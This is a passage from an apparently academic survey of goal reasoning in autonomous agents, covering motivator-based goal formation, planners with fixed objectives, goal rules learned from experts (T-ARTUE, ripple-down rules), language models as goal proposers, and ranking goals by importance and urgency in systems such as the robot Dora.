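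Wilson and colleagues compared M-ARTUE with ARTUE in a simulated Mars landscape. The agents had to get up to three rovers to given destinations within a fixed number of actions. The task had three levels of difficulty, with hazards more common at the harder levels. M-ARTUE did about as well as ARTUE, without needing rules written for the domain.

This result shows that general motivators can save work, but it gives little evidence that they make an agent less brittle. If the hazards had included important situations that ARTUE's rules didn't cover, M-ARTUE should have done better than ARTUE. If the rules covered all the hazards, the comparison didn't test unforeseen situations. The agents' task was also to reach assigned destinations, so it could show little about the value of goals that nobody assigned.

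### Where the brittleness goes

M-ARTUE's approach should help most with wrong priorities, because urgency changes with the agent's situation. But the designer still has to put the motivators on a common scale. Suppose that late in the example the rover's battery is nearly empty, so the urgency of opportunity rises to its maximum, which the designer set at 1.0. Driving to the destination would use all the remaining power, so the opportunity fitness of that plan falls to zero. The destination still scores 0.96 and recharging only 0.92, so the rover will drive to its destination and be stranded there. A higher maximum would prevent this, but the designer would have to foresee the problem.

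The motivators also can't rank goals the agent doesn't consider. For M-ARTUE to shelter a ship from a storm, "ship sheltered" has to be a possible goal, and the planner has to know how to achieve it. The opportunity motivator will favour shelter only if the planner's model predicts that the storm will damage the ship and leave it with fewer available actions. Similarly, MADbot's planner had no model of battery charge, so an opportunity motivator that relied on that planner couldn't have accounted for the battery.

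Likewise, M-ARTUE controlling the underwater vehicle in unfriendly waters would have a reason to stay silent only if its planner predicted that surfacing could lead to capture. It can also still mistake the causes of events, because it explains them in the same way as ARTUE. And it could still switch back and forth between goals. For instance, exploring uses power, which makes saving power more urgent, and recharging makes it less urgent again.

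Replacing hand-written rules with general drives moves much of the brittleness into the scoring functions, the list of possible goals and the planner's model. This can be an improvement, since the agent needs the model for planning anyway and three motivators are easier to maintain than hundreds of rules. But an error in the scoring functions can affect every choice the agent makes, while a bad rule causes trouble only in the situations it matches.

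*Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) points out that the designer of an agent like MADbot has to know its motivator functions in advance, and proposes that the agent examine its own plan at run time to identify the goals it needs. The agent could find a weak point in the plan, such as a long drive on little power, and form a goal to reduce the risk. The designer would then not have to list every risk beforehand. But the agent would miss the risk of driving over ice if it didn't know that ice is slippery.

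### A planner with one fixed objective

In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (2017), Paredes and Ruml questioned whether an agent needs a separate mechanism for forming goals. They re-examined three scenarios from Battle of Survival, an open-source strategy game, in which ARTUE had outperformed agents that kept their original goal. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha had taken this result as support for a separate goal-reasoning component.

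In the original resource-gathering scenario, a titanium deposit may be closer than the one the agent knows about. In the escort scenario, an enemy stays hidden until it attacks, and by then it is too late to send defenders. In the exploration scenario, some routes are blocked, so some goals are impossible.

Paredes and Ruml rebuilt the scenarios in a simpler grid world called Harvester World, where a harvester collects food and takes it to a base. The agent earns 50 points for each delivery. It loses 1 point for each move by the harvester, 1 for each square a defender crosses to reach the harvester, and 10 when the harvester shares a square with an enemy. The agent's only objective is to maximise its total reward.

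Their planner, GROH-wOW, uses hindsight optimization, which McKenney and Ruml later used for their ship. It takes the action with the highest average reward across the possible worlds it simulates.

| Scenario | What the agent doesn't know at first | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | The location of a closer source of food | Found food at position 4 and took it back to base, instead of going on to position 7 |
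| Escort | The locations of the food and an enemy | Sent a defender with the harvester before it had seen the enemy |
| Exploration | The obstacles, which cut off one of two food sources | Tried to reach that food, found the way blocked, and went for the other |

The rewards explain these choices. If the base is at position 0, a round trip to the food at position 4 takes eight moves and earns 50 − 8 = 42 points, while a trip to position 7 earns only 36. Suppose that taking the defender along loses 4 points, and that an enemy would catch an unescorted harvester once in five of the ten imagined worlds, for an average loss of 5 points. Taking the defender loses less, so the agent doesn't need a rule about when to form the goal of protecting the harvester.

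Paredes and Ruml's tests were small. They ran the resource-gathering scenario on a single row of ten squares for ten time steps, the exploration scenario on one map, and the escort scenario on ten maps for 100 steps each, and reported similar behaviour on all ten. They described what the agent did but published no total scores, and they didn't run ARTUE or any other agent in Harvester World. Their results therefore can't show whether GROH-wOW would do better than ARTUE.

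They do support the narrower claim that a planner can behave sensibly without a separate component for forming goals if it considers what might be hidden. GROH-wOW did so in scenarios similar to those of Klenk and colleagues, who had compared goal reasoning with planners that didn't consider hidden possibilities. Paredes and Ruml argued that GROH-wOW was doing goal reasoning in another form. When it imagines food in an unexplored square, for example, it in effect creates the goal of fetching that food, and the reward takes the place of ARTUE's intensities. Liu and colleagues had also reported that their reward-driven planning agent could be set up to pursue one or several goals, and that it then performed comparably with some recent experimental agents.

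### What goal-reasoning researchers could reply

GROH-wOW's planner has the same weakness as ARTUE, because its designers had already anticipated the surprises. The agent didn't know where the enemy was, but it knew that there might be one and exactly how it would move. The designers also gave the planner a short list of useful high-level actions for each scenario, such as taking the harvester and defender to the food together. If an enemy of an unknown kind had appeared, none of the imagined worlds would have included it, and ARTUE would have needed an explanation and a matching principle for it.

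A stronger reply is that the agent's objective was fixed. Everything it did in Harvester World served one standing goal, as did the patrols of McKenney and Ruml's ship. If something destroyed the base, the agent could no longer earn points for deliveries but would still lose one for each move, so its best plan would be to stay still unless an enemy came near. Addison was concerned with situations like this, in which events invalidate an agent's goals and it has little guidance about what to do next. M-ARTUE's exploration motivator could still give the harvester a reason to move.

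Paredes and Ruml could add a reward for exploring to their planner's objective, and the planner would then explore too. The reward would express much the same preference as the motivator in the other design. In both cases, the designer would have to realise beforehand that exploring is worthwhile when the usual work is impossible.

Goal-reasoning researchers could also point to computational limits. The Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle had weak processors, so its software had to be efficient. In the work on the drone team, the researchers considered it intractable to specify in advance how every drone should respond to every possible combination of sensor readings. If a separate component first chooses a goal, each drone's controller needs only the responses relevant to that goal.

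Paredes and Ruml accepted that a single planner couldn't handle a problem as large as coordinating an emergency response, so they suggested using planners at several levels. For example, a high-level planner might decide to rescue survivors, and a lower-level planner would treat that as its goal. The high-level planner would do much of what a goal formulation component does, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. The approaches still differ in practice, because a planner needs a model that predicts the results of a rescue, while a rule needs only the conditions for attempting one.

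*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that uses one planning method to form goals, refine them and revise them when events don't go as expected. The method breaks large tasks into smaller ones, as ARTUE's planner does. This design supports Paredes and Ruml's view that forming goals doesn't require special mechanisms. But people usually have to specify how each task can be broken down, so planners of this type can also fail in situations nobody foresaw.

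## Learning which goal to form

An expert can let the agent run and correct it when it picks the wrong goal, instead of writing rules for every situation in advance. The agent learns its goal formulation rules from these corrections. Each rule has conditions, a goal and a priority, and each part needs its own kind of teaching signal.

To learn the conditions for forming a goal, an agent needs examples of situations paired with the right goal. One example doesn't show which facts about the situation mattered, so the agent needs either several examples or a teacher who points out the relevant facts. The teacher can teach a goal's priority by giving a number or saying which of two goals should come first.

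Learning the goal itself is harder if it isn't already on a list. The agent could learn from a record of what happened next in a similar situation. Powell and colleagues describe a 2010 method for video games, by Weber and others, in which the agent finds the stored game state most similar to its own, checks how that game had changed a few actions later, and aims for the same change. For example, if the stored game had gained two towers, the agent would set out to build two more.

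### How T-ARTUE retrieves a case

Powell and colleagues' agent, T-ARTUE (Trainable ARTUE), learns conditions and priorities from an expert. It detects and explains unexpected events as ARTUE does, but it has a library of cases instead of hand-written principles. Each case contains a situation, the unexpected event, the agent's explanation of it, a goal and the goal's intensity.

When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE compares the new situation with its cases and takes the goal from the most similar one. Every fact in a case has a weight, which starts at 1. The similarity is:

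similarity = total weight of the case's facts that also hold now / total weight of all the case's facts

T-ARTUE also adjusts this score for the case's intensity so that a poor match with an important goal does not outscore a close match with a minor one.

Equal weights work badly because most facts are irrelevant. Suppose a stored case links the goal of sheltering to 50 facts, one of which is that there are signs of a storm. When a second storm comes, the ships are in different places and only 20 of the facts match, so the similarity is 0.4. On a calm day with the ships near their old positions, 30 facts might match, for a similarity of 0.6. The agent would then have more reason to shelter in calm weather than in a storm.

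Suppose training leaves the storm fact's weight at 1 and reduces the other 49 weights to 0.01 each, for a total of 1.49. The second storm now scores 1.19/1.49, or about 0.8, and the calm day scores 0.30/1.49, or about 0.2.

### When T-ARTUE asks, and when it should have

The less similar the best case is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask the expert for help. If we ignore the adjustment for intensity, the probability of asking is 1 minus the similarity. In the example, it would ask about the second storm with a probability of 0.6 before training and 0.2 afterwards. T-ARTUE can ask only about its present situation, whereas many learning programs can choose to ask about the example that would teach them most.

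At first, the expert names a goal and its intensity, and T-ARTUE stores a new case. Once it has several cases with the same goal, it searches for combinations of facts that occur in at least three of them. It turns these into possible rules, such as "if there are signs of a storm, shelter", and shows them to the expert. If the expert confirms any, T-ARTUE adjusts the weights to favour the facts in those rules. An expert who rejects them all has to name the goal.

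The expert can also criticise T-ARTUE's choices after a run, either by recommending a different goal or by pointing out which facts should have mattered. For example, T-ARTUE may rescue a sinking ship but then fail to continue to port, because it gives too little weight to the fact that the ship is now safe. Criticism can correct mistakes that T-ARTUE doesn't ask about. If its weights are bad, it may rate a case with the wrong goal as very similar to the current situation, and it is unlikely to ask the expert when similarity is high.

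Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on the SubHunt and Iceberg scenarios, with 30 runs of each from different random starting conditions, and repeated the training ten times. A program acted as the expert. When it criticised every mistake, T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's performance after 5 runs of SubHunt and 15 of Iceberg.

The agent asked an average of 11.2 questions during training on Iceberg, nearly all of them in the first ten runs. On SubHunt it asked an average of 26.9, spread more evenly across the runs, and Powell and colleagues left the reason for this difference to future research. These counts don't include the criticisms, so they understate how much teaching the agent received.

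When the expert noticed only some of the mistakes, T-ARTUE took longer to learn but eventually did almost as well. With no criticism at all, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it made a wrong assumption early on that it couldn't correct by asking questions. It learned quickly when an attentive and reliable expert watched it handle variations on one scenario. The experiment did not test how it would handle a kind of event it had never encountered in training.

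### Building a tree of exceptions

In a later system, the expert gives a reason with every correction. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) extends ActorSim, a goal-reasoning toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Programmers had previously written ActorSim's goal rules in Java, so the rules were difficult for anyone else to change.

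Ripple-down rules come from medicine, where pathologists used them to teach a computer to interpret blood tests. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that experts mostly justify a conclusion in a particular context rather than explain how they reached it. The expert therefore looks at a case with the wrong answer and says what makes it different from an earlier case where the same rule was right, and never has to supply a complete set of rules.

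A small tree for buildings after an earthquake shows how this works. The trainer starts with a default rule that buildings need no goal, and then makes three corrections:

1. The agents ignore a building that nobody has searched. The trainer gives it the goal "scout", and the system adds an exception to the default rule for unscouted buildings.
2. The agents ignore a building that is on fire but already scouted. The exception for unscouted buildings doesn't apply, so the system adds an alternative after it, for burning buildings.
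3. The agents scout a building that is both burning and unscouted, but the trainer wants them to put out the fire. The system compares it with the building from the first correction, which wasn't burning, and adds an exception for this difference.

The resulting tree is:

- Always: no goal
  - except if the building is unscouted: scout it
    - except if it is burning: douse it
  - otherwise, if it is burning: douse it

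The system doesn't delete or rewrite any rule. It keeps the case that prompted each rule, called a cornerstone case, and a new exception has to distinguish the new case from the old one, so the building from the first correction still gets the goal of scouting.

Brameld and colleagues' trainer taught something close to the first two corrections. Under their published rules, a building that is both burning and unscouted gets only a scouting goal. A separate set of rules puts dousing before scouting, but these rules can only order existing goals, and this building has no dousing goal.

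Local corrections can also require the trainer to teach the same thing twice. If the trainer adds an exception to the last line of the tree to keep agents out of burning buildings that are about to collapse, the agents will still enter such a building if it is unscouted. Richards describes a similar problem in a version that gives several conclusions at once, and reports that commercial systems can apply a correction to every rule that would repeat the mistake.

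### The rescue simulation and the tenfold claim

Brameld and colleagues tested their system in the RoboCup Rescue simulator, in which ambulances, fire engines and police respond to an earthquake. The trainer can pause the simulation and rewind it to the moment of a mistake, so that the new rule refers to the right situation. The trainer's map shows only what the agents know, so the trainer can't base corrections on facts the agents couldn't use.

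| | Test city | Kobe | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Rescue agents | 3 | 90 | 36 |
| Buildings | 37 | 757 | 927 |
| Roads | 58 | 1,602 | 3,059 |
| Goals created | 99 | 1,305 | 1,380 |

In the test city, the trainer taught six rules for forming goals and three for ordering them. Three of the six covered fires at different stages, because the system didn't generalise from one stage to the next. Kobe needed one more rule, to clear a blocked road if civilians were trapped on it. Montreal needed no further rules, so ten were enough for all three cities.

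Brameld and colleagues say preliminary results suggest that ActorSim can now manage at least ten times as many goals. However, they don't report how many goals the earlier version could manage, and they didn't run that version on these maps. The Kobe map produced about 13 times as many goals as the test city, but it also had far more buildings, roads and people. A hand-written rule to scout every unscouted building would produce just as many scouting goals as a learned one.

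The count also doesn't show how many people the agents rescued, or whether they did better than agents with the old rules. The system sometimes took up to ten seconds to respond, while the competition allows only one second. Still, the experiment shows that a trainer can teach usable rules without programming in Java, and that rules from two cities can work in a third with the same kinds of problems.

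### Questions, reasons and unfamiliar situations

ActorSim's ten rules seem to involve less teaching than T-ARTUE's 11 to 27 questions plus criticism, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. One plausible reason for a difference is that T-ARTUE's agent still has to work out which of the many facts mattered after the expert names a goal. ActorSim's trainer selects the relevant fact, so a single correction can produce a usable rule. According to Richards, experts using a commercial pathology system took about a minute per rule, even when the system already had thousands.

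T-ARTUE makes up for some of this by asking for help, whereas ActorSim's trainer has to notice the mistakes. Noticing them could be difficult in a city with more than a thousand goals.

The rule tree is easier to read because a reader can trace a goal to a rule and to the case that prompted that rule, although a long chain of exceptions takes some effort to follow. T-ARTUE's proposed rules are just as readable, but its choices depend on weights spread over many cases, so an expert who confirms a rule still can't predict exactly what the agent will do next.

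Neither system reliably recognises a situation unlike those it has learned from. T-ARTUE should ask for help when few of the stored facts match the current situation. But its similarity score counts only facts in the stored case, so a new fact doesn't lower the score. In an example from Powell and colleagues, the agent has learned to resume its delivery after a storm. When a nearby ship asks for help, the agent doesn't treat the request as an important difference, so it carries on with the delivery.

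ActorSim's tree always gives an answer, even if that answer is "no goal". In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues proposed that systems of this type record the range of values seen in cases that followed the same path through the rules, and warn the user if a new case has a value outside that range. This could catch an unusually hot fire, but not a chemical leak if the system has no way to represent one. Such warnings can also be pointless. Richards reports that a related system needed extra knowledge to avoid checks such as whether a male patient was ovulating.

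### Language models as proposers of goals

A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text what people do in different situations, so it might suggest a sensible goal without any corrections. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI systems as mostly reactive, with behaviour that depends on prompts, preset objectives or reward functions. Several recent projects, though, have used language models to supply goals to planners and robots.

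*LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir, 2025) describes characters built for a firefighter training simulation. In the simulation, a car is on fire with a person inside, and there is an extinguisher nearby. Whenever the situation changes in an important way, a small language model, Mistral, receives the character's role, a description of the situation and a list of possible goals. It chooses one goal, and a classical planner works out the actions to achieve it.

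The list of goals still comes from hand-written code. A programmer defined five general goals: do nothing, save someone, put out a fire, heal someone and call the firefighters. Each has its own conditions, so "heal Peter" appears only if Peter is injured. The language model replaces only the priority numbers and the finer conditions, such as whether a bystander should attempt a rescue.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir tried nine combinations of characters and judged the behaviour plausible, but did not measure success rates. A firefighter instructed to put out fires first sometimes saved the person instead. The paramedic and the bystander also put the rescue first despite their role descriptions, and the bystander stayed back only when given detailed, strict instructions. A larger model might follow its role more closely, but instructions would still only make a choice more likely, whereas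 a ripple-down rule applies whenever its conditions hold.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, went further by having a language model create the list of goals. Their household robot, GAP, watches what a user does and tries to help without being asked. The language model reads the activity logs, names goals such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and labels the actions that belong to each. For every goal, GAP then learns the order in which the user usually moves things. It also trains a separate network to predict which goal comes next and when. A planner uses these predictions to decide which objects to move and avoids repeating moves that the user has rejected.

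The tests of GAP used three simulated households and two kinds of simulated user. One followed a script and didn't respond explicitly to the robot. For the other, a language model decided whether to accept each unexpected action, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The table gives the user actions the robot saved, minus the extra actions needed to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of the number the user would have needed alone.

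| Method | User who reacts | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| SLaTe-PRO, an earlier method | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK, an earlier method | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| Robot that knows the user's next moves | 44.4% | 51.3% |

With the language model alone, the user who reacted had to perform about 2.7 times as many actions as with no robot. The model had up to two weeks of the user's activity, but it predicted individual moves directly, without GAP's goals or planner. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK had performed much better when Patel and Chernova scored them against fixed records of human behaviour, which can't show a user putting a bowl back or one mistake leading to the next.

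The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of naming goals, because GAP also learned the timing of actions and which moves the user accepted. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer one might do much better alone. GPT-4o mini also simulated the user who reacted, and Patel and Chernova say that studies with real people are still needed.

GAP shows that a designer needn't write the list of goals or the conditions for each one. The designer still has to specify what the robot can do and how it weighs possible actions. A later section covers whether the robot should have permission to act on its guesses.

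A planner can also check a language model's suggestions. In *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning* (2025), a user asks for three snacks and a coffee that the robot can't provide. The language model proposes similar goals, such as three snacks and water, until a classical planner finds one the robot can achieve. The planner can't confirm that the user would want the water. The system improved on other combinations of language models and planners by 52.45 per cent, and it also ran on a real robot.

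### The gaps a learner inherits

All these systems copy goals that people chose, whether those people are experts, users or the many writers whose text trained a language model. If those people never faced a situation, the system has no example of what to do in it. ActorSim's rules worked in Montreal because the city had the same kinds of problems as Kobe. GAP can learn to prepare breakfast by watching someone make it, but it won't learn to deal with a burst pipe by watching a household that has never had one.

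A learner can also pick up what a user chooses without learning why. Patel and Chernova point out that a user's goals depend on things the robot can't observe, such as hunger and tiredness, so GAP has to rely on past behaviour and what the robot can observe. If someone makes coffee at eight because they are tired, the robot may learn only that they want coffee at eight.

Language models are trained on far more situations than any one teacher has seen, but they tend to repeat what was common in their training. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose its own tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it repeated a task because it hadn't recorded doing it. When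 a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice but didn't save the advice. Nachkov and colleagues suggest training models to choose tasks, since the existing training had mostly taught them to solve tasks set by others.

An agent can learn some priorities without copying a teacher. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that predicts how quickly it is improving at different goals and uses these predictions to decide which to practise. The predictions are based on the agent's own performance, so nobody has to rank the goals. But improving at a goal doesn't make it useful, so an agent that is getting better at stacking cups would have a reason to keep stacking them even if nobody needed it to.

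## Choosing among self-generated goals by importance and urgency

An agent that forms its own goals soon has more than it can pursue. Goal arbitration is the choice of which one to pursue now. MADbot's arbitration component was never built, and ARTUE compared goals using a single fixed number for each.

An agent that rates each goal only by a single strength can't tell how long a goal can wait or how delay would affect it. Suppose a household robot gives a strength of 6 both to replacing the smoke alarm's battery, which will last another month, and to putting out the rubbish, which a lorry will collect in ten minutes. The robot can put off replacing the battery, though this becomes more pressing as the month runs out. It can't put off the rubbish, because that goal becomes worthless once the lorry has gone.

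### Importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

Beaudoin and Sloman proposed that an agent assess its goals in four ways. This assessment is slower than estimating insistence, which only determines whether a goal gets the agent's attention.

The first criterion is importance. Some goals matter to the agent in themselves, for instance because of its moral preferences or its attitude to other people. Others have derivative importance, which comes from a further goal they serve. A subgoal of a very important goal can still be unimportant if there are other ways to achieve that goal. Catching the 9.10 train to a wedding matters little if the 9.20 will also arrive in time.

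Urgency relates time to a goal's costs and benefits, and it comes in two forms. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of 15 minutes. Gradual urgency applies when delay makes the result worse but the goal can still be achieved, as when a student loses 5 points for each day an essay is late.

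The two forms of urgency differ in how a delay affects the outcome. Ignoring the walk to the platform, the traveller loses nothing by waiting ten minutes at a quarter to five, but misses the whole journey by waiting twenty. The student loses 5 points for each of the first two days of delay. The traveller's urgency is measured in minutes and the student's in points per day, so a designer who wants a single urgency score has to convert between them.

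Urgency also does not always rise steadily. Sowing seeds is urgent in spring, stops being urgent when the season ends, and becomes urgent again the next spring. If a designer made urgency grow with the time since the goal was formed, a gardening robot that missed the spring would rate sowing as more urgent in midwinter than it had in spring.

Beaudoin and Sloman describe a related case in which delay changes the chance of a loss. The longer someone leaves a bicycle unlocked, the more likely a thief is to take it, but the bicycle is either stolen or not. A designer could treat this as gradual urgency by multiplying the chance of theft per hour by the bicycle's value, but would first have to assign that value.

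Pursuing a goal takes resources, including planning time, and may require the agent to abandon other goals. An agent that ignores these demands can get stuck on a hopeless goal. Beaudoin and Sloman's example is Prolog, a programming language that processes goals in the order given and can't skip a difficult one unless the programmer adds further control.

An opportunity is a situation that reduces the time or effort needed for one or more goals. If the robot is already up a ladder changing a bulb beside the smoke alarm, replacing the alarm's battery takes a minute instead of fifteen. It can reasonably do that before something more important.

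The agent won't always have time to assess all four. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that if a goal is obviously very urgent and important, the agent should start planning without first estimating how long planning will take.

### Three rankings of the same goals

Suppose the robot scores importance and urgency from 0 to 10 and has a third goal, taking a parcel to the post office. The numbers are illustrative.

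| Goal | Importance | Urgency | Product | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the alarm battery | 10 | 2 | 20 | 15 minutes | A month |
| Post the parcel | 6 | 5 | 30 | 60 minutes | 2 hours |
| Put out the rubbish | 3 | 9 | 27 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The three ways of ranking the goals give three different orders:

- **By importance:** battery, parcel, rubbish
- **By urgency:** rubbish, parcel, battery
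- **By the product:** parcel, rubbish, battery

Here the robot should order its tasks by urgency. It can put out the rubbish, post the parcel with almost an hour to spare, and then see to the alarm. Either of the other orders would make it miss the lorry.

Now suppose the post office closes in 60 minutes instead of two hours, which raises the parcel's urgency to 7 and its product to 42. All three rankings stay the same, but the robot no longer has time for everything. If it goes by urgency, it spends five minutes on the rubbish and reaches the post office too late. If it goes by the product, it misses the lorry but posts the more important parcel. Going by importance is worst, because the robot spends 15 minutes on a battery that could have waited a month and misses both deadlines.

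Ranking goals by urgency works well when the robot has time for all of them, but poorly when it has to drop some. Ranking them by the product of importance and urgency works better in the second case but worse in the first. To do well in both, the robot would have to check which goals fit together in the available time before ranking them, which is already a small planning problem.

Another weakness of the product is that it depends on where the urgency scale starts. If the designer adds 5 to every urgency score in the table, the gaps between the scores stay the same, but the products become 70, 60 and 42, and the order changes to match importance. Multiplying makes sense only if zero urgency has a definite meaning, as it does in Norman's alarms, where zero means that the goal isn't yet worth thinking about.

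### Whether goals need a common scale

The robot can rank its goals this way only if it can score them all on the same scale of importance. Beaudoin and Sloman denied that this is always possible for separate concerns, such as health and friendship. An agent may therefore have only a partial ordering of its goals, with some pairs unranked.

They gave two further reasons. The first is that an agent can act on information that isn't a quantity. An administrator who won't tolerate unjustified discrimination may oppose a proposal as soon as they see that it discriminates. The administrator doesn't need a number to apply this norm, though one could describe it as a number so large that nothing outweighs it.

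The other reason concerns consistency. On a common scale, an agent that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Beaudoin and Sloman wrote that people's rankings don't always follow this pattern. A simple rule shows how an agent could come to break it. Suppose a robot prefers whichever of two goals does better on at least two of three measures:

| Goal | Importance | Urgency | Cheapness |
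|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Goal A is more important and more urgent than B, B is more important than C and needs fewer resources, and C is more urgent than A and needs fewer resources. Each comparison looks sensible, but together they form a cycle, so the robot has no best goal.

The opposing approach gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and has the agent aim for the highest. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) surveys ways of modelling robots' motivations and values like this. The main argument for this approach is that a robot with one body has to do one thing at a time, so it has to rank its goals. If its rankings are circular, it may drop A for C, C for B and B for A, wasting effort on each switch. On this view, the inconsistency Beaudoin and Sloman found in people is a fault that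 a designer has no reason to copy.

That is a good argument against circular rankings, but a weaker one against partial orderings, because a robot with two unranked goals can still act by picking either. But suppose it can't rank repairing a gate against visiting a lonely neighbour, even if the repair would be a little late. If it switches freely between unranked goals, it could leave the gate for the neighbour, then the neighbour for the gate, and end up with a late repair and no visit. It can avoid this by switching only to goals it ranks above its current one.

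With a common scale, the designer must decide how much each concern counts against every other, including concerns that seldom conflict, and a bad weighting may go unnoticed until those concerns do conflict. A partial ordering lets the designer leave the hard comparisons open but requires a rule for picking among unranked goals. The robot's behaviour is then harder to predict, because it may depend on which goal came first.

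### When to interrupt, and how often

Preemption means suspending the current goal in favour of another. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the effects of delay and switching, as well as on which goal matters more. Let W be the loss from making the new goal wait until the agent finishes the current one, S the loss from delaying the current goal, and K the loss from switching away and back. The agent should switch if W > S + K.

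For example, suppose the robot has 20 minutes of mopping left when it remembers the rubbish. If the lorry comes in 10 minutes, finishing the floor first would lose the whole value of the rubbish goal, so W is 3. If S is 0.5 and K is 1, the robot should stop mopping. If the lorry comes in 30 minutes, the robot can finish the floor and still be in time, so W is 0 and it should keep mopping, even though the rubbish is equally important in both cases.

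Switching goals takes physical work, such as walking to another room or mopping again where someone has stepped, and mental work to suspend a plan and resume it. To reduce this work, Beaudoin and Sloman suggested having the agent estimate how much time it has for planning and choose a quicker method if time is short, so that it finishes more plans before being interrupted.

If an agent ignores the time and effort of switching goals, it can thrash, switching so often that it gets little done. Suppose the robot looks after a kitchen and a workshop two minutes apart. The need to clean each room rises by 1 point a minute while the robot is elsewhere and falls by 1 point a minute while it cleans there. If the robot always goes to the room with the greater need, it will set off for the other room almost as soon as it arrives and spend nearly all its time in the corridor.

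One remedy is to require the other goal to lead by some margin m before the robot switches, much like the bonus Clarion gives its current goal. When the robot arrives, the room it has come to clean leads by m. The lead shrinks by 2 points a minute, so it takes m minutes for the other room to lead by m instead. The robot therefore cleans for m minutes for every two it spends walking:

share of time spent cleaning = m / (m + 2)

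A margin of 2 lets the robot clean for half the time, and a margin of 8 lets it clean for 80 per cent. But the larger margin makes it ignore a new goal that leads its current one by 7. Unless that lead grows, the robot won't turn to the new goal until it has finished what it is doing.

A second remedy is to set a time for reconsidering. If the robot always works for eight minutes before comparing its goals again, it also cleans for 80 per cent of the time. The new goal that leads by 7 now waits at most eight minutes, but a fire may wait as long, when it would have exceeded the margin and interrupted the robot immediately. In *GRUE*, an architecture for agents in computer games and other fast-changing worlds, the agent instead reconsiders when the situation changes (Gordon, 2005). This deals with the fire, but in a busy world the agent would be reconsidering all the time.

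Thresholds that rise with the agent's workload, such as Norman's, only keep minor goals from reaching this comparison. They don't help the robot in the corridor, because it has already accepted both goals. A designer could reasonably combine a margin for everyday goals, a limit on how long any goal can wait, and an exception for emergencies.

### Goal management in a robot called Dora

*A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (Hanheide, Hawes and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that applied Beaudoin and Sloman's ideas in a working robot, Dora. Dora forms a goal to explore each new space it detects. It also forms goals to work out what kind of room it has found, which it does by looking for typical objects.

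As in Beaudoin's design, a quick filter determines which goals surface. Slower processes then decide which of those to activate, and the planner works only on the activated goals. The process that generated a goal labels it with an importance and an urgency, keeps those labels up to date, and removes the goal if it no longer applies.

Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues explain in *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension* how Dora filled in these labels. The system estimated a goal's importance by how much the robot would learn from achieving it, and weighed this against the planner's estimate of the cost. They left urgency out because they hadn't given any of the robot's drives priority over the others.

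They compared this system with one that gave the planner a single combined goal, to explore every place and categorise every room. In a simulation of a corridor and five rooms, they ran the version with goal management eight times and the version without it seven times.

| | Goal management | One combined goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls to the planner per run | 31.1 | 79.0 |
| Average time per call | 0.29 seconds | 0.62 seconds |
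| Average planning time per run | 8.9 seconds | 48.8 seconds |

Each call to the planner took longer with the combined goal because the planner had to plan for everything at once. There were also more calls, because the robot's discoveries are more likely to disrupt a long plan. The gap widened as the robot's map grew. This is good evidence that choosing a goal first makes planning easier. It is weaker evidence about whether Dora chose well, because the comparison covers planning time and not distance travelled or time to finish.

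In *Home Alone*, Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues describe a later test in a real flat in Birmingham. Someone gave Dora a short tour that left out one of the two bedrooms, and Dora then had to complete the map and categorise the bedrooms and the kitchen by itself. It ranked its goals by three criteria in turn:

1. Goals it had tried fewer times came first.
2. Among those, goals with a higher priority came first. Exploring and categorising had the same priority, and patrolling places it already knew had a lower one.
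3. Among those, it compared how much it expected to learn with how far it would have to travel.

This gives a complete ranking without having to convert, for example, failed attempts into distance, but an earlier criterion always overrides a later one. Read literally, the first criterion would rank an untried patrol above categorising a bedroom that Dora had failed to categorise once, although in the tests Dora patrolled only when it had no other goals left. The third criterion does need a common scale, because the value of exploring depended on the amount of free space and the value of categorising on the number of places in the room. The designers therefore had to make floor space comparable with places.

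Dora completed the task in 18 of 21 runs. In five of the successful runs, it first failed to detect the open space in the bedroom that the tour had skipped. It ran out of things to explore, began to patrol, passed the bedroom door again and detected the space. The new goal had a higher priority than patrolling, so Dora broke off the patrol immediately. This was an easy case of preemption, since Dora loses almost nothing by abandoning a patrol.

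Dora also set a goal aside temporarily if it took too long. The limit for categorising a room was six minutes. Categorising took about three and a half minutes on average, but the time varied a lot. In one run, Dora spent six minutes on a room without success, explored elsewhere, and came back to it later. Without a limit, it might have stayed in the room indefinitely, but the limit sometimes cut off a search that only needed more time.

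The three failures occurred because Dora never detected the open space in the skipped bedroom and so never formed a goal to explore it, not because of how it ranked its goals. The runs also didn't test the rest of the framework much. After the tour, the filter let every type of goal through, and none of the goals had a deadline, so the runs can't show how well the design handles urgency.

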